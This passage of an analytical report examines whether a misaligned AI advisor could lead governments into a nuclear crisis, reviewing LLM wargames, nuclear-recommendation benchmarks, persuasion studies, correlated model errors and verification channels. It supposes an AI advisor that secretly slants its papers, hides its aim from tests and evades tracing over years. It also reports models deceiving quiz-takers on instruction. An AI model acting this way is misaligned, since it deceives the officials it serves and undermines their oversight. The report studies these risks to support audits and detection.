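Chupilkin's games all start before anyone has made a threat or moved any forces. In that sense, they have the most peaceful start of any of these experiments. But the ranking of outcomes gives each agent a strong incentive to strike first, and the victim of a surprise attack cannot retaliate. Two nuclear powers whose arsenals could survive an attack do not have that strong incentive. Under these rules, GPT-5 was right when it reasoned in one game that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff".

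When the agents got through the first round without a war, they almost never started one later. Under the basic rules, 29 of the 80 games got past the first round, and 28 of those stayed peaceful to the end. With messages, 47 got past it and 46 stayed peaceful. This is only weak evidence against a gradual worsening of relations, because nothing happened between rounds that could have worsened them, such as a military exercise that could be misread or an advisor's comments on the other side.

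First-round wars fell from 51 to 33 when agents could send messages, even though they could not read each other's messages until the next round. The prospect of being able to talk was apparently enough to reduce the number of wars.

The models behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the two-agent games of unknown length, while 96% of all GPT-5's games ended in war. Chupilkin presents the work mainly as a way of testing theories and does not claim that the results apply to real states.

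### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most publicised simulation, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, the models wrote an assessment, predicted their rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which could differ. The moves formed a 30-step ladder from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns in total.

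At least one side made nuclear threats or gestures in all 21 games, and both sides did in 95% of them. According to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), 95% of the games also involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets rather than cities. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Both 95% figures are shares of games, but Peter W. Singer's essay for AI Frontiers repeats a common version of the result, that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which makes it sound as though nearly every decision was to launch.

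None of Payne's seven scenarios begins in calm relations. In one, a territorial dispute has become a test of a leader's resolve in front of allies. Two are confrontations between a rising power and a declining one. In others, the rival is about to launch a nuclear strike, is trying to overthrow the government, or has nuclear forces facing the player's own across a disputed territory. The mildest is a race for the last accessible deposits of rare earth minerals. Its prompt contains a threat and a 15-turn deadline but no mention of troops, so it starts as roughly a near crisis. The results therefore apply almost entirely to how models behave once a crisis exists.

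The nuclear strike scenario is still relevant because it amounts to a false alarm. In the prompt, intelligence agencies report "with high confidence" that the rival is in the final stages of preparing an attack, and the player is told that hesitation means annihilation. No second source is included that might disagree. Two of the three cases of full-scale nuclear war came from this scenario, one of them by the fourth turn. A model that accepts such a warning can therefore go to war over it quickly. The experiment does not show whether a human leader would accept one, because the scenario supplies the belief that an advisor would have to create in the leader's mind.

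One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadline scenarios also differ from the others in their stakes, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. If it is most of the explanation, a model that looks restrained in tests without deadlines could give much more aggressive advice once someone said, or earlier advice indicated, that time was short.

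### Two objections to Payne's rules

Critics have focused on two features of the game. One is an accident rule, meant to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level move, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps higher. At 10% per move, a model that made ten such moves would have about a 65% chance of at least one accident.

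Two of the three full-scale wars were accidents of this kind. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, but the game turned both into attacks on cities. Payne reports this, but also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach the top of the ladder, which the evidence does not support. His counts of how often each model crossed each nuclear threshold include these two cases. The counts for tactical use may also include strikes that no model chose, since an accident could turn a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike.

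*Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post written with AI assistance, makes the other objection, that the models were only following the rules of a game that rewarded territory and gave nothing for making peace. Payne's appendix largely supports this. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side with enough territory won the game. Fighting reduced both sides' forces, but there was no separate penalty for deaths. Another rule may have worked against restraint. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat against cities counted for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat. Payne included this rule to preserve the distinction between threatening and using nuclear weapons.

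Such rules make it less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The models could not see the numerical values of the moves, but they could see territory change hands and learn from it. The rules don't explain everything, because all three models played by them and behaved differently. GPT-5.2 held back in the games without deadlines even though it lost every one of them. The tournament is better evidence about differences between models than about how often any of them would favour nuclear use in a setting where peace had value.

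In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object more broadly that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between language models produces data about language models and very little about how people would handle a crisis. This objection applies only partly to an AI advisor, because the advisor would itself be a model and data about models are therefore useful. But none of the games described so far includes the officials who would read its advice.

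Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because of what is in their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. If this explanation is right, an AI advisor with no hidden aim could still lean towards firmness. Rivera and colleagues suggested much the same in 2024, but neither team tested the idea.

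### Models that recommend

An advisor recommends decisions but does not make them, so tests that ask a model what a state should do are more relevant to this question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models. Several, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. In the game, each model was given a history of nine rounds of escalation, and launching was always the winning move, so this too tests behavior late in a crisis. Some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Two governments using the same model in different languages might therefore get different advice.

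The largest test of recommendations is the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers then varied which country was deciding and how threatening the situation sounded. Eight current models answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

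The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23% for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and each model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. These results are very different from those of Payne's tournament. The formats are too dissimilar for a clean comparison, but models seem much less warlike when they only have to give advice and have no territory to win.

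Telling the models that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Which country was deciding mattered more, with the share averaging 31% across all the models for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since North Korea's real position might justify different advice.

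The answers were also inconsistent. In the escalation scenarios, all five runs of the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not tell whether the answer was typical. This inconsistency also makes a biased advisor harder to detect, because any single hawkish answer could be due to chance.

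Repeated testing makes a tendency to escalate much harder to hide. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 900 answers from each system to distinguish one that recommends nuclear threats 20% of the time from one that does so 15% of the time. A laboratory could collect those answers in an afternoon, while it would take centuries for enough real crises to occur. However, a system with a concealed aim might recognise a test and answer honestly, in which case the test would not reveal the aim.

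The benchmark's 25 arms control scenarios are its least publicised part and the most relevant to peacetime. They ask whether a state should cooperate with an arms control agreement, a decision governments make in calm years. GLM declined to cooperate in 72% of answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 favoured cooperation more often than not. A model's caution in crisis scenarios did not predict its answers on arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it declined arms control more often than five of the seven other models. A government that chose an AI advisor for its restraint in simulated crises could end up with one that often advises against arms control agreements.

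Making the models choose from a list of options probably exaggerates this. In a smaller trial, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options, and the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 answers proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

### How readily people believe a misleading model

None of these tests measures whether anyone would follow the advice. The best evidence on that comes from members of the public. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions about trivia, illusions and future events, and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, most of them chatted with a persuader, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers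 secretly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

| Persuader | Wrong answers when arguing for the right one | Wrong answers when arguing for the wrong one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 46% | 34 points |
| Paid human | 15% | 35% | 20 points |

Some people would have chosen the wrong answer without any help, so the 46% overstates the effect of the deception. The last column is a better measure of the persuader's influence. Switching the model from honesty to deception raised the rate of wrong answers by 34 percentage points, compared with about 20 for a human persuader. The participants knew their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. Analysis of the conversations suggests that the model did better partly because it expressed more conviction.

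Two details make the result less alarming for a national security staff. Most participants resisted most of the deception, even though they could not look anything up. The model's influence also faded over the ten questions as its unreliability became apparent, while the human persuaders' influence did not. The experiment is one of the few to measure how fast trust falls after errors are exposed. But the model misled people about half the time, on questions with known answers. Readers would have far less reason to stop trusting an advisor that slanted only its judgements about one rival and was accurate about everything else.

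People also hold their quiz answers lightly. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) tests something closer to a worldview. In the study, several leading models discussed conspiracy theories with people, sometimes arguing against the theory and sometimes for it, with permission to lie. On average, the models raised belief about as much as they lowered it, although arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes. People the model had misled rated it as more informative than did people it had corrected, and came away trusting AI more.

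In the same experiment, a later correction reversed the false belief, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. Instructing the other models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting one. This last result is the most relevant here, because an AI advisor limited to genuine material works under a similar constraint.

How far the comparison holds depends on the false belief being promoted. Few accurate facts support the claim that the moon landings were faked, so a model that has to be truthful has little to use in arguing for it. An advisor slanting its account of a quiet rival would have many accurate facts to choose from, so a rule of accuracy may not protect officials as well as it protected the participants in that experiment.

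Liu and colleagues cite research in which AI-written messages changed attitudes to gun control about as much as messages written by people. They also cite a finding that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. This suggests that a single conversation can have lasting effects, at least when the model argues for the truth.

Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts facing the same situation. The experts were there for comparison and received no advice from the models.

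### A direct test

These experiments differ from the case of a misaligned AI advisor in several ways. A model playing a president has a different role from one drafting papers for a president. Escalating without being asked is also different from making a steady, concealed effort to worsen relations. Unlike officials, quiz-takers recruited online have no colleagues to consult, no classified sources and no settled view of the question. There is also little research on the subject. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened nearly 80,000 papers and other records and identified 12 papers that evaluate AI for foreign policy work. They attribute this to secrecy among both governments and suppliers, and to the difficulty of defining a correct answer.

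A direct test is still possible. An article in War on the Rocks calls for wargames run as scientific experiments, with controlled variables, enough repetitions for statistical analysis, and AI systems in the roles they have on real staffs. In such a game, researchers could recruit former officials and intelligence analysts into small teams, each serving the government of an imaginary nuclear power, while other players run the rival state. At each session, a team would receive a file of reports too long to read in full, along with an AI system's summary and draft options.

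Half the teams would have an honest advisor, and the rest would have one secretly instructed to make relations worse using only the reports in the file. Half of each group would begin in a quiet rivalry and half in a crisis. Participants would agree beforehand that the exercise might involve deception, and would learn afterwards what had happened. The researchers would record which of the five conditions for a nuclear crisis each team met, from trust in the advisor to the involvement of nuclear forces, to find where the sequence usually stops.

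Cost is the main obstacle. If 5% of the honestly advised teams ended up in a nuclear crisis and 15% of the others did, the researchers would need about 140 teams in each of the four groups to detect the difference reliably. Studying beliefs would be cheaper, because about 63 people per group would be enough to detect a moderate shift (half a standard deviation) in how hostile they thought the rival was. A first trial could give analysts either an honest or a slanted summary of the same file and ask for their assessment. This would test the second condition but none of the later ones.

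Even the full version would have weaknesses. Players know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than real officials. Players who have agreed to possible deception may also be more suspicious than officials who have used a system for years without trouble. If the system is secretly instructed to slant its advice, the test can show how slanted advice affects readers, but not whether any system would develop the goal of slanting its advice on its own.

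Comparing the calm and crisis groups would still be worth the expense. If slanted advice influenced the teams in a crisis but not the calm ones, the sceptic's view that advice can only exploit a crisis would have its first experimental support. If the advice led calm teams to put forces on alert, and the rival's players responded in kind, that view would be very hard to defend.

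## Whether other sources would expose the false picture

Players in such a wargame would know only what was in the file and in the advisor's summary. A real government has other ways to learn about a rival. Whether those sources would expose a false picture depends largely on what the advisor has claimed. Officials can check a claim about troops in hours or days, but they may never be able to settle a claim about what a rival's leaders intend.

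### What each channel can check

The speeds in this table are rough judgements.

| Channel | What it can check | Usual speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other intelligence agencies | Whether the original reports support an assessment | Hours for one report, weeks for a full estimate | Often rely on the same reports |
| Allies | The same, sometimes with sources of their own | Days to weeks | Much of their intelligence is shared |
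| Embassies | The political mood, visible preparations in the capital | Days | Local officials may lie or not know |
| Commercial satellite images | Troops, ships, construction | Hours to days | Show equipment, not plans |
| Journalists | Public events, sometimes secret ones | Days to months | May depend on official leaks |
| Treaty notifications | Whether a launch or exercise was planned | Usually before the event | Cover only what the treaty lists |
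| The rival's statements, including hotline calls | The rival's own explanation | Minutes to days | The rival has reasons to lie |

Satellite images have improved the most. Planet, an American company, photographs most of the Earth's land every day. In 2021 researchers in California used its pictures to find more than a hundred missile silos that China was building in the desert near Yumen. People without access to secrets can therefore check a claim about a new base. But photographs don't show how many warheads are on a missile or why an army has moved.

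In the winter of 2021–22, commercial images showed Russian forces gathering around Ukraine, and hardly anyone disputed that they were there. American and British intelligence concluded that Russia would invade. French intelligence thought an invasion unlikely because Russia stood to lose so much. Only the invasion on 24 February 2022 settled the question, and it showed that the more alarming assessment was right. A second opinion about a rival's intentions can therefore be less accurate than the first.

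A competing agency is most useful when it has its own experts. Before the Iraq war, many American analysts thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which employs enrichment experts, judged that the tubes were probably meant for something else, and its dissent appeared in the October 2002 intelligence estimate. An agency with similar expertise could challenge an AI advisor's reading of genuine documents if its analysts read the documents and not just the summary.

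Embassy staff and journalists can report whether a capital appears to be preparing for war. If they talk to people close to the country's leaders, they can also contradict a claim that those leaders have become more hostile. But their impressions are no easier to verify than the advisor's claims, and they have the least access in closed states, where officials most need their reports.

The rival can deny the claim, but a guilty government would deny it too. A denial is more convincing if the rival also offers to let someone check. In May 1967 Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, offered to take the Soviet ambassador to the north of the country to see that no army was massing against Syria. The ambassador declined. A hotline lets leaders ask for an explanation within minutes, but it does not help them decide whether to believe the answer.

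These channels therefore protect much better against the sudden route than against the gradual one. Several agencies could check an advisor's report that a rival was dispersing its mobile missiles, but a judgement that the rival's restraint was probably tactical concerns intentions, which they could not observe directly. Officials could make such judgements easier to check by asking for dated forecasts, such as the probability that the rival will hold a certain exercise by June. One wrong forecast would prove little, but checking a few hundred would show whether the advisor regularly expected more hostility than occurred.

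### Treaty notifications after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Besides capping each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, it provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, data exchanges twice a year and launch notifications, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

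Most of this verification had stopped years before New START expired. Inspections paused in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, notifications and telemetry (the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight). The United States did the same in response, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts. The treaty's expiry mainly removed the legal limits. In February 2026 the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* noted that the two countries had no binding limits on their arsenals for the first time in many decades, and no active negotiations on new ones.

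Without treaty inspections, it is harder to check how many warheads Russia's missiles carry. Many missiles can carry more than they normally do. If an advisor wrote that Russia was quietly adding warheads to its existing missiles, satellites could not settle the matter. Inspectors used to be able to choose a missile and count its warheads, but analysts now have to rely more on estimates, which are easier to slant.

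In August 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said that Russia still notifies the United States of missile launches on a reciprocal basis, according to the state outlet RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The practice probably rests on a 1988 agreement, which Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* describes as a model for how technical measures can survive extreme political tension. A more ambitious plan for a joint centre to exchange launch data failed.

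China has no comparable agreement with the United States. It notified several countries before testing a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific in July 2026, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* reports that New Zealand's foreign minister complained that his country was notified only "hours" before the launch. The following month, the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice. According to their text, reproduced in the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), 145 countries already take part in one notification scheme, the Hague Code of Conduct. China has not joined it. India and Pakistan agreed in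 1991, four years after the Brasstacks crisis, to warn each other of large exercises. In 2005 they agreed to do the same for ballistic missile tests.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States declared that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration has two sentences on the subject (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026) and sets no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

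Earlier talks ended when relations soured. Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine, and China declined to follow up a November 2023 arms control meeting because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This seriously weakens agreed transparency as a check on the gradual route, because if slanted advice damaged relations, governments might close some of the channels that could have contradicted it. Launch notices are a partial exception, but a government learns from them only that a particular missile is on a test flight.

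### Finding an error, tracing it and changing course

"Exposure" can mean that someone finds a claim is false, that someone traces the falsehood to the advisor, or that leaders change course. The claims about Iraq's weapons in 2002–03 show that one of these can happen without the others, although the deceivers in that case were human and at least one of them used forged documents.

On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. This did not stop the American-led invasion, which began less than two weeks later. The war's supporters had other arguments, some of them also false, and the troops were already in place. Fawzi's inspection in 1967 had equally little effect on Egypt.

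Tracing a false claim to its origin took longer. About six weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Security Council that the country had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The main source was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had not let American officers question. The CIA eventually concluded that he had made the story up, and it withdrew his reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

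An AI advisor's slanted judgements could be harder to trace than a fabricated story. Analysts often make honest mistakes, so people would naturally correct a wrong assessment without investigating its cause. By then the text may have passed through several offices and lost the label showing that an AI wrote it, as Shanahan warns can happen. If the advisor only leans towards the firmer option, there may be no individual error to trace.

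The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review and audit logs for high-risk uses of AI, including military decision support and systems close to nuclear weapons. A log of what the advisor read and wrote would let reviewers look for a pattern. Suppose experienced officials, given the same files, chose the firmer of two options half the time, while the advisor recommended it 60% of the time. Reviewers would need about 200 logged recommendations to detect the difference reliably. The difference alone wouldn't show whether the advisor was misaligned, badly trained or right more often than the officials, but the government could stop using it without knowing which.

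Leaders might keep the policy even after reviewers found the pattern, because by then the rival might have taken real countermeasures and politicians might have staked their reputations on being tough. Leaders can also change course without anyone finding the source of the false picture, as Pakistan's did in 2008, a year before investigators identified the hoax caller. That is enough to prevent a war in the short term, but if the source were an AI advisor, it would still be writing papers for them.

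### Whether the channels are independent

A second source is a much weaker check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. This was a problem before AI. On 8 September 2002 the New York Times, relying on American officials, reported that Iraq had sought the aluminium tubes for its nuclear programme. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the article on television the same day. Viewers could reasonably have taken the article as independent confirmation of the government's view.

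AI could spread the problem to agencies that seem to have nothing in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

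Buying from different developers would remove only a little of this overlap. In the larger set, a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and a shared underlying architecture by about 8. One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. An agency that used one to check the other would have had almost no warning when both were wrong.

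More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. Part of this may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same error wherever the key was wrong. But the same pattern appeared when 20 models rated job applicants and their ratings were compared with human ones. Kim and colleagues also cite separate work by Goel and colleagues, which found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. All of these models are now obsolete, and if the trend has continued, their successors share even more of their errors.

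In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used some models to judge other models' answers, much as a government might ask one AI system to review another's work. Each judge overrated the models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own developer.

Another study resembles a government in which every department has its own model. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of the applicants. All 20 firms rejected about 20% of the applicants, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, so not all of the overlap was error. Even so, the firms' models provided far fewer than 20 independent opinions.

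Review by several agencies could offer much less protection if they tend to make the same mistakes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose three agencies review a slanted assessment, and each has an even chance of noticing the slant. If they are independent, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. If they use one model on the same data and always succeed or fail together, they miss it 50% of the time. If they succeed or fail together in half of the cases and are independent in the rest, all three miss it about 31% of the time.

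A second AI model, even an honest one, might well reach the advisor's conclusion if it received only the documents the advisor had selected. The same problem would arise if one agency used another agency's AI-written assessments as source material. An analyst who went back to the full collection of original reports would be a better check than a second model working from selected or summarized material.

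Two models can make the same mistakes without having the same aim. Kim and colleagues measured honest errors on exam questions and job applications, not whether one model could detect that another was slanting its advice. A second developer's model might not share the aim of worsening relations, and could then help counter a deliberate slant even if it had many of the same gaps in its knowledge. It would be less useful if both models had learned a preference for firmness from the same books on strategy, as Panda and Reddie's explanation would imply.

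### Whether officials consult a second source

An independent source helps only if somebody consults it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) tested this in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* with 69 participants on a university course, who played city managers forecasting figures such as the number of grant applicants. Participants made a forecast, received advice, and then gave a final figure. The experimenters wrote all the advice in advance but told participants it came from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

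Participants mostly averaged the sources they had. When only the city's system advised them, they gave its recommendation a weight of about 0.65 in their final forecasts and their own first guess 0.35. When they also saw the personal assistant's recommendation, the weights were about 0.35 for the first guess, 0.37 for the city's system and 0.28 for the assistant.

Averaging a slanted recommendation with other advice reduces its effect but doesn't expose the slant. Suppose an official rates a rival's hostility at 30 out of 100, a slanted advisor says 80, and an honest second source says 30. With the weights from the experiment, the official would move to about 63 after hearing only the advisor, or about 49 after hearing both. The second source removes less than half of the advisor's effect, and the official may never ask why the two disagreed by 50 points. The weights are averages from a forecasting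 game and are imprecisely estimated.

In other rounds, participants had to type a short code within a time limit to see the assistant's recommendation. They saw it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. In some of the remaining rounds, they tried but ran out of time. Over ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never saw the second recommendation, and only three saw it every time.

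Whether participants obtained the advice seemed to depend more on the person than on the round. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 29 people obtained it both times and 28 neither time. Liu and Sinchaisri calculate that if everyone had been equally likely to obtain it in each round, about 18 would have done so twice and 17 not at all. If a government left officials to decide whether to seek a second opinion, some might therefore always check and others never. Students with a few points at stake are a poor guide to how intelligence officers would behave, since checking sources is part of an officer's job. But consulting another agency also takes much more effort than typing ten characters, and in calm times an official may see no reason to do it.

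### Time and the risk of exposure

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, described a project on whether AI could wipe out humanity in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues concluded that an AI system could do so only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of key physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions long enough to succeed, and kept going without human support.

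The subject was extinction, which is far harder to bring about than a crisis. An AI advisor would not need to control any weapons or outlast its users, because governments would move the forces themselves. It would still need persuasion and concealment. "Long enough" would mean until the two sides were reacting to each other, which could take weeks on the sudden route and years on the gradual one.

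The gradual route therefore gives other people much more time to discover what is happening. Suppose there is a fixed chance *r* each month that officials trace the slant to the advisor and stop using it. The share of attempts that last *n* months is then (1 − *r*)^*n*. The rates below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Length of the attempt | Still unexposed at 1% a month | Still unexposed at 5% a month |
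|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 99% | 97% |
| Three years | 70% | 16% |
| Ten years | 30% | 0.2% |

The ten-year row is another reason to doubt that advice could turn friendly states into enemies, which would probably take at least that long. For quiet rivals, a few years might be enough, so whether exposure is likely in that time depends on the monthly risk. Poor tracing alone could reduce that risk from 5% to 1%. This would happen if someone found a slanted judgement wrong in 5% of months, but officials connected only one in five of those findings with the advisor.

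Uncertainty about the monthly risk of exposure makes long survival more likely than the average risk would suggest. If 1% and 5% are equally likely, the average is 3%, and an advisor facing a 3% monthly risk would have less than a 3% chance of lasting ten years. But averaging the table's ten-year survival figures for 1% and 5% gives 15%, almost all of it from the 1% case. Three years without an exposure would raise the probability of the 1% case from 50% to about 82%. If officials thought a misaligned advisor might be at work, the lack of an exposure would be partly evidence that their checks were weak.

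A three-week deception looks safe for the advisor in the table only because the table applies the same monthly rates to both routes. A sudden claim attracts far more attention. If officials had a 20% chance each day of discovering that reported troop movements were false, fewer than 1% of such claims would last three weeks. Sensors would expose a false report of missiles in flight within minutes. The gradual route relies on claims that are hard to check, but it takes years.

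How quickly governments act also affects the sudden route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, where one panellist argued that delay in responding to a possible nuclear escalation can itself be calming, because diplomacy through human channels is slower and more restrained. The paper contrasts this with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy, which treats AI adoption as a race. If AI shortened the time between a warning and a response from ten days to two, governments could still use satellites to look for troops, but an ally or an embassy might not answer in time.

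Exposure would come too late to undo some effects of the gradual route. If officials in A discovered after two and a half years that their advisor had been slanting its papers, B would still have the missiles it had bought in response. A could explain what had happened, and B's leaders might welcome a reason to step back, but they might also suspect that A was blaming a machine for its own policy.
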